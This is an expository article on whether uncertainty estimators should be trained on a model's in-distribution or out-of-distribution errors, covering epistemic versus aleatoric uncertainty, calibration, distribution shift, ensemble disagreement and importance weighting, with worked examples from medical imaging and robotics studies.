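# Training uncertainty estimators on in-distribution or out-of-distribution errors

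## Epistemic uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means giving each prediction a number that indicates how much to trust it. One way is to train a second model on the first model's errors to predict how wrong the first model is likely to be on a new input. These predictions depend on which errors the second model learned from. The errors can come from inputs similar to the first model's training data (in-distribution) or from unfamiliar kinds of input (out-of-distribution), and researchers disagree about which to use.

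Suppose a hospital trains a program to find disease in chest X-rays, and a second hospital with different scanners and patients wants to use it. The developers want a warning beside any reading that is probably wrong. They have a record of the program's mistakes on the first hospital's patients, but little or no such record from the second. They could distort some images, or pay radiologists at the second hospital to label a few hundred cases. They must decide which of these mistakes to train the warning system on.

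Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied a similar case in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two image classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), fitted a small error detector to the classifiers' right and wrong answers on held-out NIH patients, and tested the detector at Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The detector's main input was the margin, the distance between a classifier's score and the threshold at which it reports a disease. The margin separated true from false reports at every site. The detector also used heatmaps of the image regions behind each answer. For one classifier, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with false reports at the NIH but more common with true reports in Hanoi, where the detector did worse with the heatmaps than without them. When refitted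 on Hanoi cases, the detector learned the correct direction of this association, but the heatmaps still brought no clear gain.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The model whose uncertainty is in question is the main predictor, and the model that forecasts its errors is the error predictor. A loss function scores one prediction against the outcome. For a blood pressure it might be the squared difference, and for a classifier minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Because the outcome at a single input can vary, the quantity of interest is the average loss over the possible outcomes, the point-wise risk:

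R(f, x) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Here f is the main predictor, x the input, Y the outcome and ℓ the loss.

Some of that risk is unavoidable for any predictor. If two patients have identical X-rays and only one is ill, any answer based on the image alone will be partly wrong for at least one of them. This unavoidable part is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain et al., 2021) measures it as the excess risk, which is the point-wise risk minus the lowest risk achievable at that input, and trains an error predictor to estimate it.

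The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce noise that looked irreducible. For example, a blood test may distinguish the two patients with identical X-rays. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought on the two terms, some of which contradict each other. One of its examples is a straight line fitted to curved data. One school calls the misfit aleatoric because it remains however much data is collected, while Lahlou and colleagues call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. Lahlou and colleagues' usage suits a method that learns from errors, because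 the recorded errors include the misfit.

More data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty if it comes from the wrong inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two types of input, 0 and 1, and a learner trained only on type 0. The labels at type 0 are fair coin flips, while every label at type 1 equals a single hidden bit. A million more examples of type 0 would leave the learner at even odds about type 1, but one example of type 1 would reveal the bit. The learner's uncertainty about type 1 is therefore epistemic by any reasonable standard. The example bears directly on which errors to use when training an uncertainty estimator, because mistakes at type 0 also contain no information about mistakes at type 1.

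### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

In-sample error, the main predictor's error on the data it trained on, is a poor guide to its error on other data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes networks that classify almost every training example correctly and then lower their training loss further by making more confident predictions. An error predictor trained only on those examples would learn to predict that the network is hardly ever wrong.

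Out-of-sample error is the error on data the model did not train on, even if that data comes from the training distribution. Patients whom the first hospital held back from training are out-of-sample but in-distribution (ID), because they come from the same distribution as the training patients. The second hospital's patients are also out-of-sample, but they come from a different distribution, which makes them out-of-distribution (OOD). The two groups are easy to confuse because both count as "new" patients. A developer who tests only on held-out patients will often overestimate the model's accuracy at other hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on external data.

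Unfamiliar data is not always harder, though. The NIH classifiers distinguished diseased from healthy patients better on the Hanoi data than on the NIH data, which Chapagai and colleagues attribute to Hanoi's cleaner labels. The direction of the shift can also matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of clinical models, those from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not vice versa.

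### How a distribution can shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Changes in the inputs are common in medicine. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory values, across three intensive-care datasets. Between any two datasets, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in all four statistics compared: mean, variance, minimum and maximum.

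Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the kinds of input associated with each outcome stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which the disease becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The same image can then warrant a very different degree of confidence. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, fewer than 1 in 100 patients with the shadow have the disease. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the figure is 32 in 100. Real differences between sites can be even larger. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one institution and 447 of 449 at another.

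The relation between input and outcome can also change, which researchers call concept shift. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of two patients with the same vital signs, one of whom is less likely to deteriorate because their hospital intervenes early. *When Validation Fails* (2025) may have measured such a shift. A model of blood pressure explained about 25% of the variance at its own institution (R² = 0.248). On outside data, using only the 16 features defined identically in both datasets, R² was −0.115, worse than predicting the average for everyone. The paper attributes this to relations between features and outcome that are specific to each institution. The inputs also differed between the sites, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

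Covariate shift doesn't change the point-wise risk at any given input, so an error predictor's training data stays accurate but may not cover the new inputs. Label shift and concept shift can change the risk even at inputs that the training data covers well, in which case the recorded errors are out of date.

The term "OOD" covers inputs as different as a blurred photograph of a dog, a dog of a breed missing from the training set, and a fox shown to a model trained to classify only cats and dogs. The model may well classify the blurred dog correctly, but any answer it can give for the fox is wrong. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) separates near OOD inputs, which are easy to mistake for familiar ones, from far OOD inputs, which are easy to spot. It also warns that a detector trained on one collection of OOD data will probably do well on that collection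 and fail on others, because the variety of OOD inputs is practically endless.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

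ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

For example, a model might make 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the first group are correct, its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. If 26 of the second group are correct, its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but both gaps increase the ECE because it uses their absolute values.

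A common way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number chosen to make its confidences fit the outcomes on held-out data. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test data share one distribution. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling without that assumption in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*. They fitted the temperature on 202 X-rays from the hospital system that supplied the training data. The networks were slightly underconfident there, so scaling raised their confidences. On X-rays from another system, one network's average confidence in its wrong answers about fluid around the lungs rose from 0.721 to 0.764, while its ECE stayed at 0.181. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and disease that they tested.

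Calibrating uncertainty is different from ranking inputs by it correctly. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidences don't help a doctor decide which readings to check. Halving every confidence of a calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing where to collect data next mostly requires the ranking, while a doctor who will act only above a certain probability also needs the confidences to be calibrated.

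Two measures of how well uncertainty estimates rank errors recur in this literature. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of inputs by estimated uncertainty with their order by actual loss. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies when the outcome to detect is binary, such as whether a prediction was wrong. It equals the chance that a randomly picked wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly picked right one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two wrong predictions have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

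AUROC can measure how well a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones, how well an estimator separates wrong predictions from right ones, or how well a detector separates OOD inputs from ID inputs, so it helps to check which task a reported value refers to. In Hanoi, one of the NIH classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.893 for finding disease, but its margin had an AUROC of only 0.685 for separating its true reports from its false ones.

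Distribution shift can also make a model's scores too high or too low overall while they still rank cases well. At the NIH, that classifier detected 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, with the same threshold, it detected fewer than 1%, although it still ranked patients with edema above those without it reasonably well (AUROC 0.83).

### Disagreement between models

The usual alternative to learning from errors is to estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same input differ. The predictions can come from an ensemble, which is a set of models, commonly neural networks trained from different random starting values. They can also come from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over a model's possible settings, with more weight on those that fit both the data and the prior assumptions. The standard formula takes the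 entropy of the averaged prediction (entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers) and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. For example, two networks might predict the probability that an image shows disease. If both predict 0.5, the formula gives 0 bits, and the method treats the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning that the image doesn't determine the answer. If one predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but the formula gives about 0.92 bits out of a total of 1, so nearly all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

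*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) found that an ensemble's total uncertainty, which includes disagreement among its models, still identified likely errors on tissue slides from a cohort on which the models had not trained. However, Lahlou and colleagues argue that models which share a wrong assumption can agree on a wrong answer, so their disagreement misses the error that comes from misspecification, where no model available to the learner matches the truth. Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

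### Four positions on which errors to use

The developers at the first hospital could follow any of four recommendations. They could train the error predictor on ID errors, the mistakes their program makes on their own held-out patients. They could train it on unfamiliar inputs, such as distorted images or images from unrelated sources, which produce kinds of failure that the held-out patients do not. They could match the errors to the expected deployment by collecting cases from the second hospital or by giving more weight to their own patients who resemble the patients there. Or they could use no errors and rely on an ensemble or a Bayesian posterior.

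## Theory: what an error predictor learns from each set of errors

Developers train an error predictor the same way whether they record the main predictor's mistakes on familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs, or a sample chosen to match deployment. The source of the errors can determine what the error predictor learns or make no difference, depending on what it is supposed to estimate and how it is trained.

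### Excess risk

DEUP (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction), the method of Lahlou and colleagues, estimates excess risk. The lowest achievable risk at each input belongs to the Bayes predictor f*, an ideal predictor that gives the best possible answer everywhere. With A(x) = R(f*, x) for this aleatoric part, the excess risk of a predictor f is

ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

With squared loss, suppose the outcome at x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The error Y − f(x) is the sum of Y − μ(x), which is noise, and μ(x) − f(x), which is the predictor's own mistake. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the noise does. This leaves

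R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The best possible prediction is μ(x), so A(x) = σ²(x) and the excess risk is (f(x) − μ(x))². For example, if patients with a certain record have a mean blood pressure of 130 and a standard deviation of 10, a model that predicts 125 has a risk of 100 + 25 = 125, of which 25 is excess.

For a classifier with log loss, let μₖ(x) be the true probability of class k and fₖ(x) the predicted one. The risk is −Σₖ μₖ log fₖ. The Bayes predictor states the true probabilities, so A(x) is their entropy, −Σₖ μₖ log μₖ. Subtracting gives

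ER(f, x) = Σₖ μₖ(x) log( μₖ(x) / fₖ(x) )

This excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true probability of disease is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5, the risk is 0.69, the entropy is 0.50 and the excess risk is the difference, 0.19.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) generalises both results. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For every such loss, the excess risk is a Bregman divergence, one of a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence.

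The size of the excess risk therefore depends on the loss. Suppose the true probability of disease is 0.99 and the model predicts 0.51. Under log loss, the excess risk is 0.62. If the loss only counts wrong diagnoses, the excess risk is zero, because the model still picks the more likely diagnosis. In the lecture *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2022) questioned whether a loss should define uncertainty at all. One reason for doubt is that a model can be right by luck. A model that has seen no data and always answers 0.5 has zero excess risk wherever the true probability is 0.5.

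### Model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty

A learner can only produce certain functions, such as straight lines or the networks that its training procedure can reach. Let h* be the best of these on average over the inputs, and h the one that the learner actually finds. The excess risk of h then has two parts:

ER(h, x) = [ R(h*, x) − A(x) ] + [ R(h, x) − R(h*, x) ]

Lahlou and colleagues call the first part model uncertainty. It comes from misspecification and is zero everywhere if the learner can reach the Bayes predictor. They call the second part approximation uncertainty, which comes from limited data and computation.

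For example, suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and a learner fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6. At x = 0 it is wrong by 1/6, a squared loss of 0.028. This loss is model uncertainty, and more data from the same range will not reduce it. A learner with only five points will fit a somewhat different line, and the difference in loss between the two lines is approximation uncertainty. At a single input this difference can be negative, because a worse line may cross the curve where the best line misses it.

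Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, divide the error more finely. They use "approximation error" for what Lahlou and colleagues call model uncertainty, and "model uncertainty" for approximation error plus estimation bias, the systematic gap between the best reachable model and the average of the models that training produces. Estimation bias comes from small datasets and from regularisation, the techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A flexible neural network may have almost no approximation error and still have a large estimation bias.

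Lahlou and colleagues argue that bias can guide data collection for neural networks, even though more data did not help the straight line. The functions a network can reach in practice depend on its training data, so new examples from a badly fitted region can reduce its bias there.

### Training on held-out errors

For a main predictor h with a fixed training set, DEUP works as follows:

1. Take labelled examples (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) that h did not train on.
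2. Apply h to each one and record its loss, e′ᵢ = ℓ(y′ᵢ, h(x′ᵢ)).
3. Train an error predictor e on the pairs (x′ᵢ, e′ᵢ), using squared loss, so that e(x) estimates the risk R(h, x).
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty. The result, u(x) = e(x) − a(x), estimates the excess risk.

A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.2 has a log loss of 1.61. Each recorded loss comes from a single outcome, so it is a noisy sample of the risk at that input. The error predictor has to average over similar inputs, and it needs more held-out data when outcomes are noisier.

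In several experiments, Lahlou and colleagues trained on the logarithm of the errors because the errors differed by orders of magnitude. This changes what the estimator learns to predict. If two similar inputs have losses of 0.01 and 1, the mean loss is 0.505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.1. An estimator trained this way is less sensitive to rare large errors, which can be a drawback in a warning system.

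The method requires out-of-sample errors but does not require them to be in-distribution. Lahlou and colleagues write that the errors may be ID or OOD, depending on what the user cares about and what data exist. They count it as an advantage over disagreement measures that developers can train DEUP for inputs somewhat unlike the training data. (When a learner keeps collecting data, each new example can supply an out-of-sample error before it joins the training set.)

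### Estimating the aleatoric part

Lahlou and colleagues describe three ways to choose a(x). If the outcome has no noise, as in some computer simulations, a(x) is zero and the risk equals the excess risk.

If we can observe several outcomes at the same input, their spread measures the noise. Biologists often repeat an assay for this reason. With squared loss and two outcomes y₁ and y₂, ½(y₁ − y₂)² equals the variance on average, so two blood pressure readings of 128 and 136 give a variance estimate of 32. A regression that predicts this quantity from the input, fitted to many such pairs, gives a(x) across the inputs.

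If neither option is available, one can still set a(x) to zero. The error predictor's output is then a cautious estimate of ignorance that includes all the noise. This does little harm if the estimates are only used to rank inputs and the noise is similar everywhere, but it fails when the noise varies. Suppose one input has a risk of 0.5, all of it noise, and another has a risk of 0.3, all of it excess. With a(x) at zero, a learner would repeatedly label the first input and gain nothing.

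How often this happens depends on the data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared true risk with true regret (another name for excess risk) for networks trained on one label per image. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across five image datasets, so on data like these, ranking by risk comes close to ranking by excess risk.

A fourth option is to set a(x) to the noise variance that many regression networks estimate with a second output. Jiménez and colleagues show that this output tends towards σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², the same quantity that e(x) estimates, because training does not separate the network's systematic errors from noise. Subtracting a(x) from e(x) would therefore remove the excess risk along with the noise where the main predictor is biased. Estimating a(x) from repeated outcomes avoids this problem because their spread does not depend on the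 main predictor.

The subtraction can also produce negative estimates, although excess risk is never negative. Lahlou and colleagues obtained such estimates at some inputs in a noisy test problem, and they advise clipping them before use.

### When the source of the errors matters

For any group of numbers, the constant with the smallest mean squared distance to them is their mean. An error predictor trained with squared loss therefore learns a mean loss. Let z stand for whatever it sees of an input, and q for the distribution of inputs in the error record. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, it converges to

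e(z) = E_q[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) | z ]

the average loss of the recorded inputs that look the same to it.

If the error predictor receives the full input x, the average includes only cases with that same x, so e(x) is the point-wise risk R(f, x) and does not depend on the distribution q. A record in which x is rare needs more cases to give a good estimate than one in which x is common, but both lead to the same number. The error predictor therefore learns the same thing from ID and OOD errors wherever both have data, provided that the relation between input and outcome is fixed and the predictor is flexible enough. When one of these conditions fails, the choice of errors matters.

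**Missing data.** The straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 never has a loss above 0.028 in that range. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4, so the loss is 4.7. An error predictor trained only on errors between 0 and 1 cannot learn this, because those errors would be the same if the true curve straightened out after 1 and followed the line. Its output at x = 2 therefore depends on its design. A decision tree repeats the value it learned nearest the edge of the data, while a typical Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that places a probability distribution over smooth curves) gradually returns to its starting assumption.

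A few unfamiliar cases in the record may not be enough. Young extends the example of the two input types so that a small fraction η of the data comes from the second type, and shows that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, a record of 500 errors has a 61% chance of containing none, and the chance falls below 1% only with a much larger record, such as 5,000. A developer who cares about such cases would do better to collect them deliberately.

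**Limited capacity.** An error predictor that is too simple to fit the losses everywhere will fit them best where it has the most data. Suppose the true losses at inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0 and 3, and the error predictor can only fit a straight line. If it trains on inputs 0 and 1 alone, it predicts 0 at all three. If 10% of its data comes from input 2 and the rest is split evenly between the others, it predicts 1.6 at input 2 and 0.6 at input 1. With equal shares it predicts 2.5 and 1, so it becomes more accurate on the unfamiliar input 2 but less accurate on the familiar input 1.

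Many error predictors receive only a summary of the input, such as a score for how much an ensemble's predictions vary. They give the same estimate to all inputs with the same score. That estimate is an average of the errors on those inputs, and the training errors determine which inputs count most in that average.

Suppose some inputs share the same variance score, but the familiar ones have a mean loss of 0.1 and the unfamiliar ones 1.1. An estimator trained on ID errors learns to predict 0.1 for that score, and one trained on OOD errors learns to predict 1.1. An estimator trained on a mixture of 90% familiar and 10% unfamiliar errors learns to predict 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.2. The table shows how far each prediction is from the truth, and the mean squared error if 10% of the inputs in deployment are unfamiliar.

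| Errors used for training | Learned value | Error on familiar inputs | Error on unfamiliar inputs | Mean squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | 0.1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.10 |
| OOD only | 1.1 | +1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 90/10 mixture | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |

Training on the mixture gives estimates that are right on average, as calibration requires, but wrong for both groups, and their squared error is barely lower than with ID errors alone. Adding a second input indicating whether a case is familiar would reduce the squared error to zero, so in this example more informative inputs help much more than a better mix of errors.

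The choice of training errors can also reverse how two variance scores are ranked by risk. Suppose familiar inputs have a mean loss of 0.5 at a second, higher score, and unfamiliar inputs have a mean loss of 0.6. An estimator trained on ID errors predicts a higher loss at the higher score (0.5 against 0.1), while one trained on OOD errors predicts a higher loss at the lower score (1.1 against 0.6). Learners using these two estimators would therefore collect different data.

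**Changed or undefined outcomes.** After a label shift or concept shift, even an estimator that sees the full input can learn different values from old and new errors. Sometimes an input has no defined outcome, as with the fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a pigeon, for which no probability of "cat" is correct, so the ordinary log loss has no value. To train or test on such errors, someone must first decide what counts as a right answer. Lahlou and colleagues had their image classifier answer yes or no separately for each class, and counted "no" to every class as the right answer for an image that belonged to none of them.

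### What the error predictor can see

Giving the estimator the full input instead of a summary could make it depend less on its error record, but a function of the full input is harder to learn. Hüllermeier objects to DEUP for this reason. An ordinary calibration method groups all cases with the same score and learns a function of one variable, whereas an error predictor must estimate the error at each input. It must also be given, or learn, how good the best possible prediction would be.

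An experiment by Lahlou and colleagues supports the first objection. They used a Gaussian process to search for the maximum of a test function with many local peaks, starting from 20 known points. A second Gaussian process, the error predictor, was given only the first one's variance. When they gave it the input as well, it overfitted and the search went worse, but on a one-dimensional function, adding the input helped. When there are few errors to learn from, a summary such as the variance may be the only practical choice, and then the source of the errors matters most.

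*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines what an error predictor can add to a classifier's own confidence. A classifier that gives a probability p already implies an estimate of its loss, which is p(1 − p) for squared loss. The paper distinguishes error predictors that receive only p, those that also receive the input, and those that receive both plus a further representation of the input, such as the network's internal activity or a doctor's notes.

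They prove that an error predictor can improve on the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated in a way the error predictor can detect. For example, a classifier might give two equally large groups of patients a 0.8 probability of disease when 95% of one group and 65% of the other are ill. The classifier is calibrated overall, and its implied loss of 0.16 is right on average, so an error predictor whose only input is this probability can add nothing. An error predictor that can distinguish the groups will learn losses of 0.07 and 0.25, but anyone with this information could also correct the classifier's probabilities. In their experiments, error predictors improved more on the classifier's own estimate when the classifier was miscalibrated within subgroups.

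If a classifier is well calibrated within every group that the error predictor can distinguish, the error predictor can learn nothing more from ID errors. But calibration on one distribution does not carry over to another, so it may still learn something new from OOD errors. ID errors can also remain useful if the error predictor has information that the classifier lacked. Gollakota and colleagues mention a hospital that has patients' medical histories while the X-ray model has only the images.

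### Errors that an ensemble shares

The reason to learn from errors, whatever their source, is that the model may be misspecified. Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true curve runs far outside the model's uncertainty band. When they add five more points and refit, the band shrinks to almost nothing everywhere, so a learner relying on it would have no reason to explore further. DEUP instead learns how large the first model's errors were at each level of its predicted variance, and gives wider and more realistic estimates. The example is a single curve chosen to illustrate the problem, and the result depends on which errors DEUP learns from. Held-out points from the two well-covered ranges alone would have shown mostly small errors.

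Jiménez and colleagues argue more generally that Bayesian and ensemble methods leave bias out of their estimates of epistemic uncertainty. A learner's loss, averaged over all the datasets it might have received and all the random choices in its training, splits into noise, bias and variance. These methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from variance alone, and part of the bias ends up in their estimate of the noise.

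They tested this on a curve that oscillates steeply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, an ensemble of neural networks fit the curve poorly, overestimated the noise and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With 500 training examples, the ensemble's average variance was 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.06, while its average bias was 0.10. The ensemble also underestimated the variance, because its members all train on the same dataset and their disagreement doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with a different one. When the researchers trained networks on 20 separate datasets, the variance was 0.013, about three times as large. Two Bayesian approximations instead gave variances many times too large.

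Two recent robotics studies found the same problem in larger models. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Under familiar conditions, disagreement among the networks ranked one-step prediction errors fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.56). When the floor became slippery, error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. All three networks ignored how the block responded to being pushed, so their predictions did not diverge when that response changed. The researchers do not expect a more varied ensemble to help.

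An error predictor trained only on familiar floors, with disagreement as its only input, would not have solved this problem. It would have learned that low disagreement means low error, and would have predicted lower error on the slippery floor. It would have needed training errors from slippery floors and an input that revealed the slipperiness, such as the gap between the last prediction and what the camera then recorded, which roughly doubled on the slippery floor.

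The other study, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), found that disagreement among five networks ranked errors well when the robot acted much as it had in the training data (0.678) but had no clear relation to errors when the actions were random (0.027). Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone. DEUP can use the same combination, since Lahlou and colleagues let the error predictor take both the variance and an estimate of how common each input is in the training data.

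Even when disagreement ranks errors correctly, its scale can be wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion, whose members shared part of their network. Training the members independently made the ensemble about half as overconfident, but 100 steps ahead its intervals still contained the true outcome only 15% of the time, when they should have contained it 68% of the time. A multiplier fitted to the observed errors, in effect a very simple error predictor, worked better. It brought every estimate into the target range for the released model, but only 17 of 36 for a model that had never seen the test data.

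### The defence of disagreement

Disagreement measures have a better theoretical basis than these failures suggest. Kotelevskii and Panov show that the usual ones estimate excess risk, the same quantity that DEUP estimates. The true probabilities in the KL formula are unknown, so a Bayesian draws a plausible substitute from the posterior, measures its divergence from the averaged prediction, and averages over many draws. With log loss, the result is exactly the standard entropy formula for disagreement. Unlike DEUP, the Bayesian method needs no held-out labels and gives an estimate at inputs where nobody has recorded an error.

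That answer is only as good as the posterior. With a single model, there are no differing predictions to compare, so the formula gives zero. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that this zero shows only that the model cannot express its epistemic uncertainty, and names DEUP among the methods that could estimate it. Ensembles have a related weakness. Young finds that, in one kind of ensemble whose members fit their training data exactly, the variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the members' random starting values. Doubling that scale would quadruple the reported uncertainty without changing what the ensemble has learned from the data.

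*JUCAL* replies that misspecification stops being a problem if the models are expressive enough, since a large neural network can fit a curve that a straight line cannot. Jiménez and colleagues accept this for approximation error but answer that estimation bias remains, because every network trained on limited data needs some regularisation. The disagreement is therefore partly about how large that bias is. It may be too small to matter when data is plentiful and the network is flexible, but those conditions are least likely at unfamiliar inputs, where training data is sparse.

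Kotelevskii and Panov also tested how well Bayesian estimates separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using ensembles of 20 networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the unfamiliar images included blurred photographs from the same classes and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. The estimate of excess risk did better than the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty on the blurred photographs (AUROC 0.78 against 0.71) but worse on the house numbers (0.74 against 0.85). They suggest that the posterior is a poor substitute for the true probabilities when no true probabilities exist, as with the pigeon.

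A model's predicted variance does measure epistemic uncertainty under a precise condition, which Ahdritz and colleagues (2025) call higher-order calibration. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) builds on their result. If a model predicts a mean probability of disease of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the largest possible, then half of all images with these scores should always be labelled as diseased and the other half never. If the mean is 0.5 and the variance is zero, each image should have a 50% chance of being labelled as diseased. Two independent labels per image can distinguish the cases, because they would always agree in the first and agree only half the time in the second. Verifying a disagreement measure therefore requires labelled data too. Because the check averages over all images with the same scores, a model can pass it on familiar images and fail on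 unfamiliar ones, just as an estimate of 0.1 can be right for one group of inputs and far too low for another.

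## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the inputs change

Developers who have only in-distribution errors can still prepare for different inputs in deployment by weighting some errors more heavily than others. How well this works depends on how much the recorded inputs overlap with the new ones. This overlap also limits what any method can guarantee.

### Importance weighting

Let p(x) be how common an input is in the error record and q(x), from here on, how common it is in deployment. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded error by

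w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Under covariate shift the point-wise risk R(f, x) stays the same, so the weighted average has the right expected value because p cancels:

Σₓ p(x) · w(x) · R(f, x) = Σₓ q(x) · R(f, x)

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves the same identity for a calibration loss and uses it to adjust a classifier's confidences without labels from deployment.

Suppose one group of patients makes up 10 of 100 validation cases but 91% of the patients in deployment. Each of these 10 cases gets a weight of 0.91/0.10 = 9.1, and each of the other 90 gets 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. If the mean loss is 1.1 in the group and 0.1 elsewhere, the unweighted average is 0.2. The weighted average is 1.01, which is the average in deployment.

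An error predictor that can't tell the two groups apart would learn 1.01 from the weighted errors instead of 0.2. For a flexible predictor that receives the full input, weighting only affects how precisely it learns each input's risk.

The price of weighting is a less precise estimate. In the example, 10 cases carry 91% of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the loss of information is the effective sample size:

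(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 829 ≈ 12

The 100 weighted errors provide about as much information as 12 errors from deployment. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that this is because, for bounded losses, the average squared weight controls the variance of the weighted loss.

The effective sample size can fall sharply when many input features shift slightly. Suppose there are d independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. The average squared weight is then e^(d/4), so 1,000 errors have an effective sample size of about 779 with one feature and about 7 with 20. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting. However, a smaller set of features may leave out whatever makes the new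 cases harder, and then the relation between features and loss changes too.

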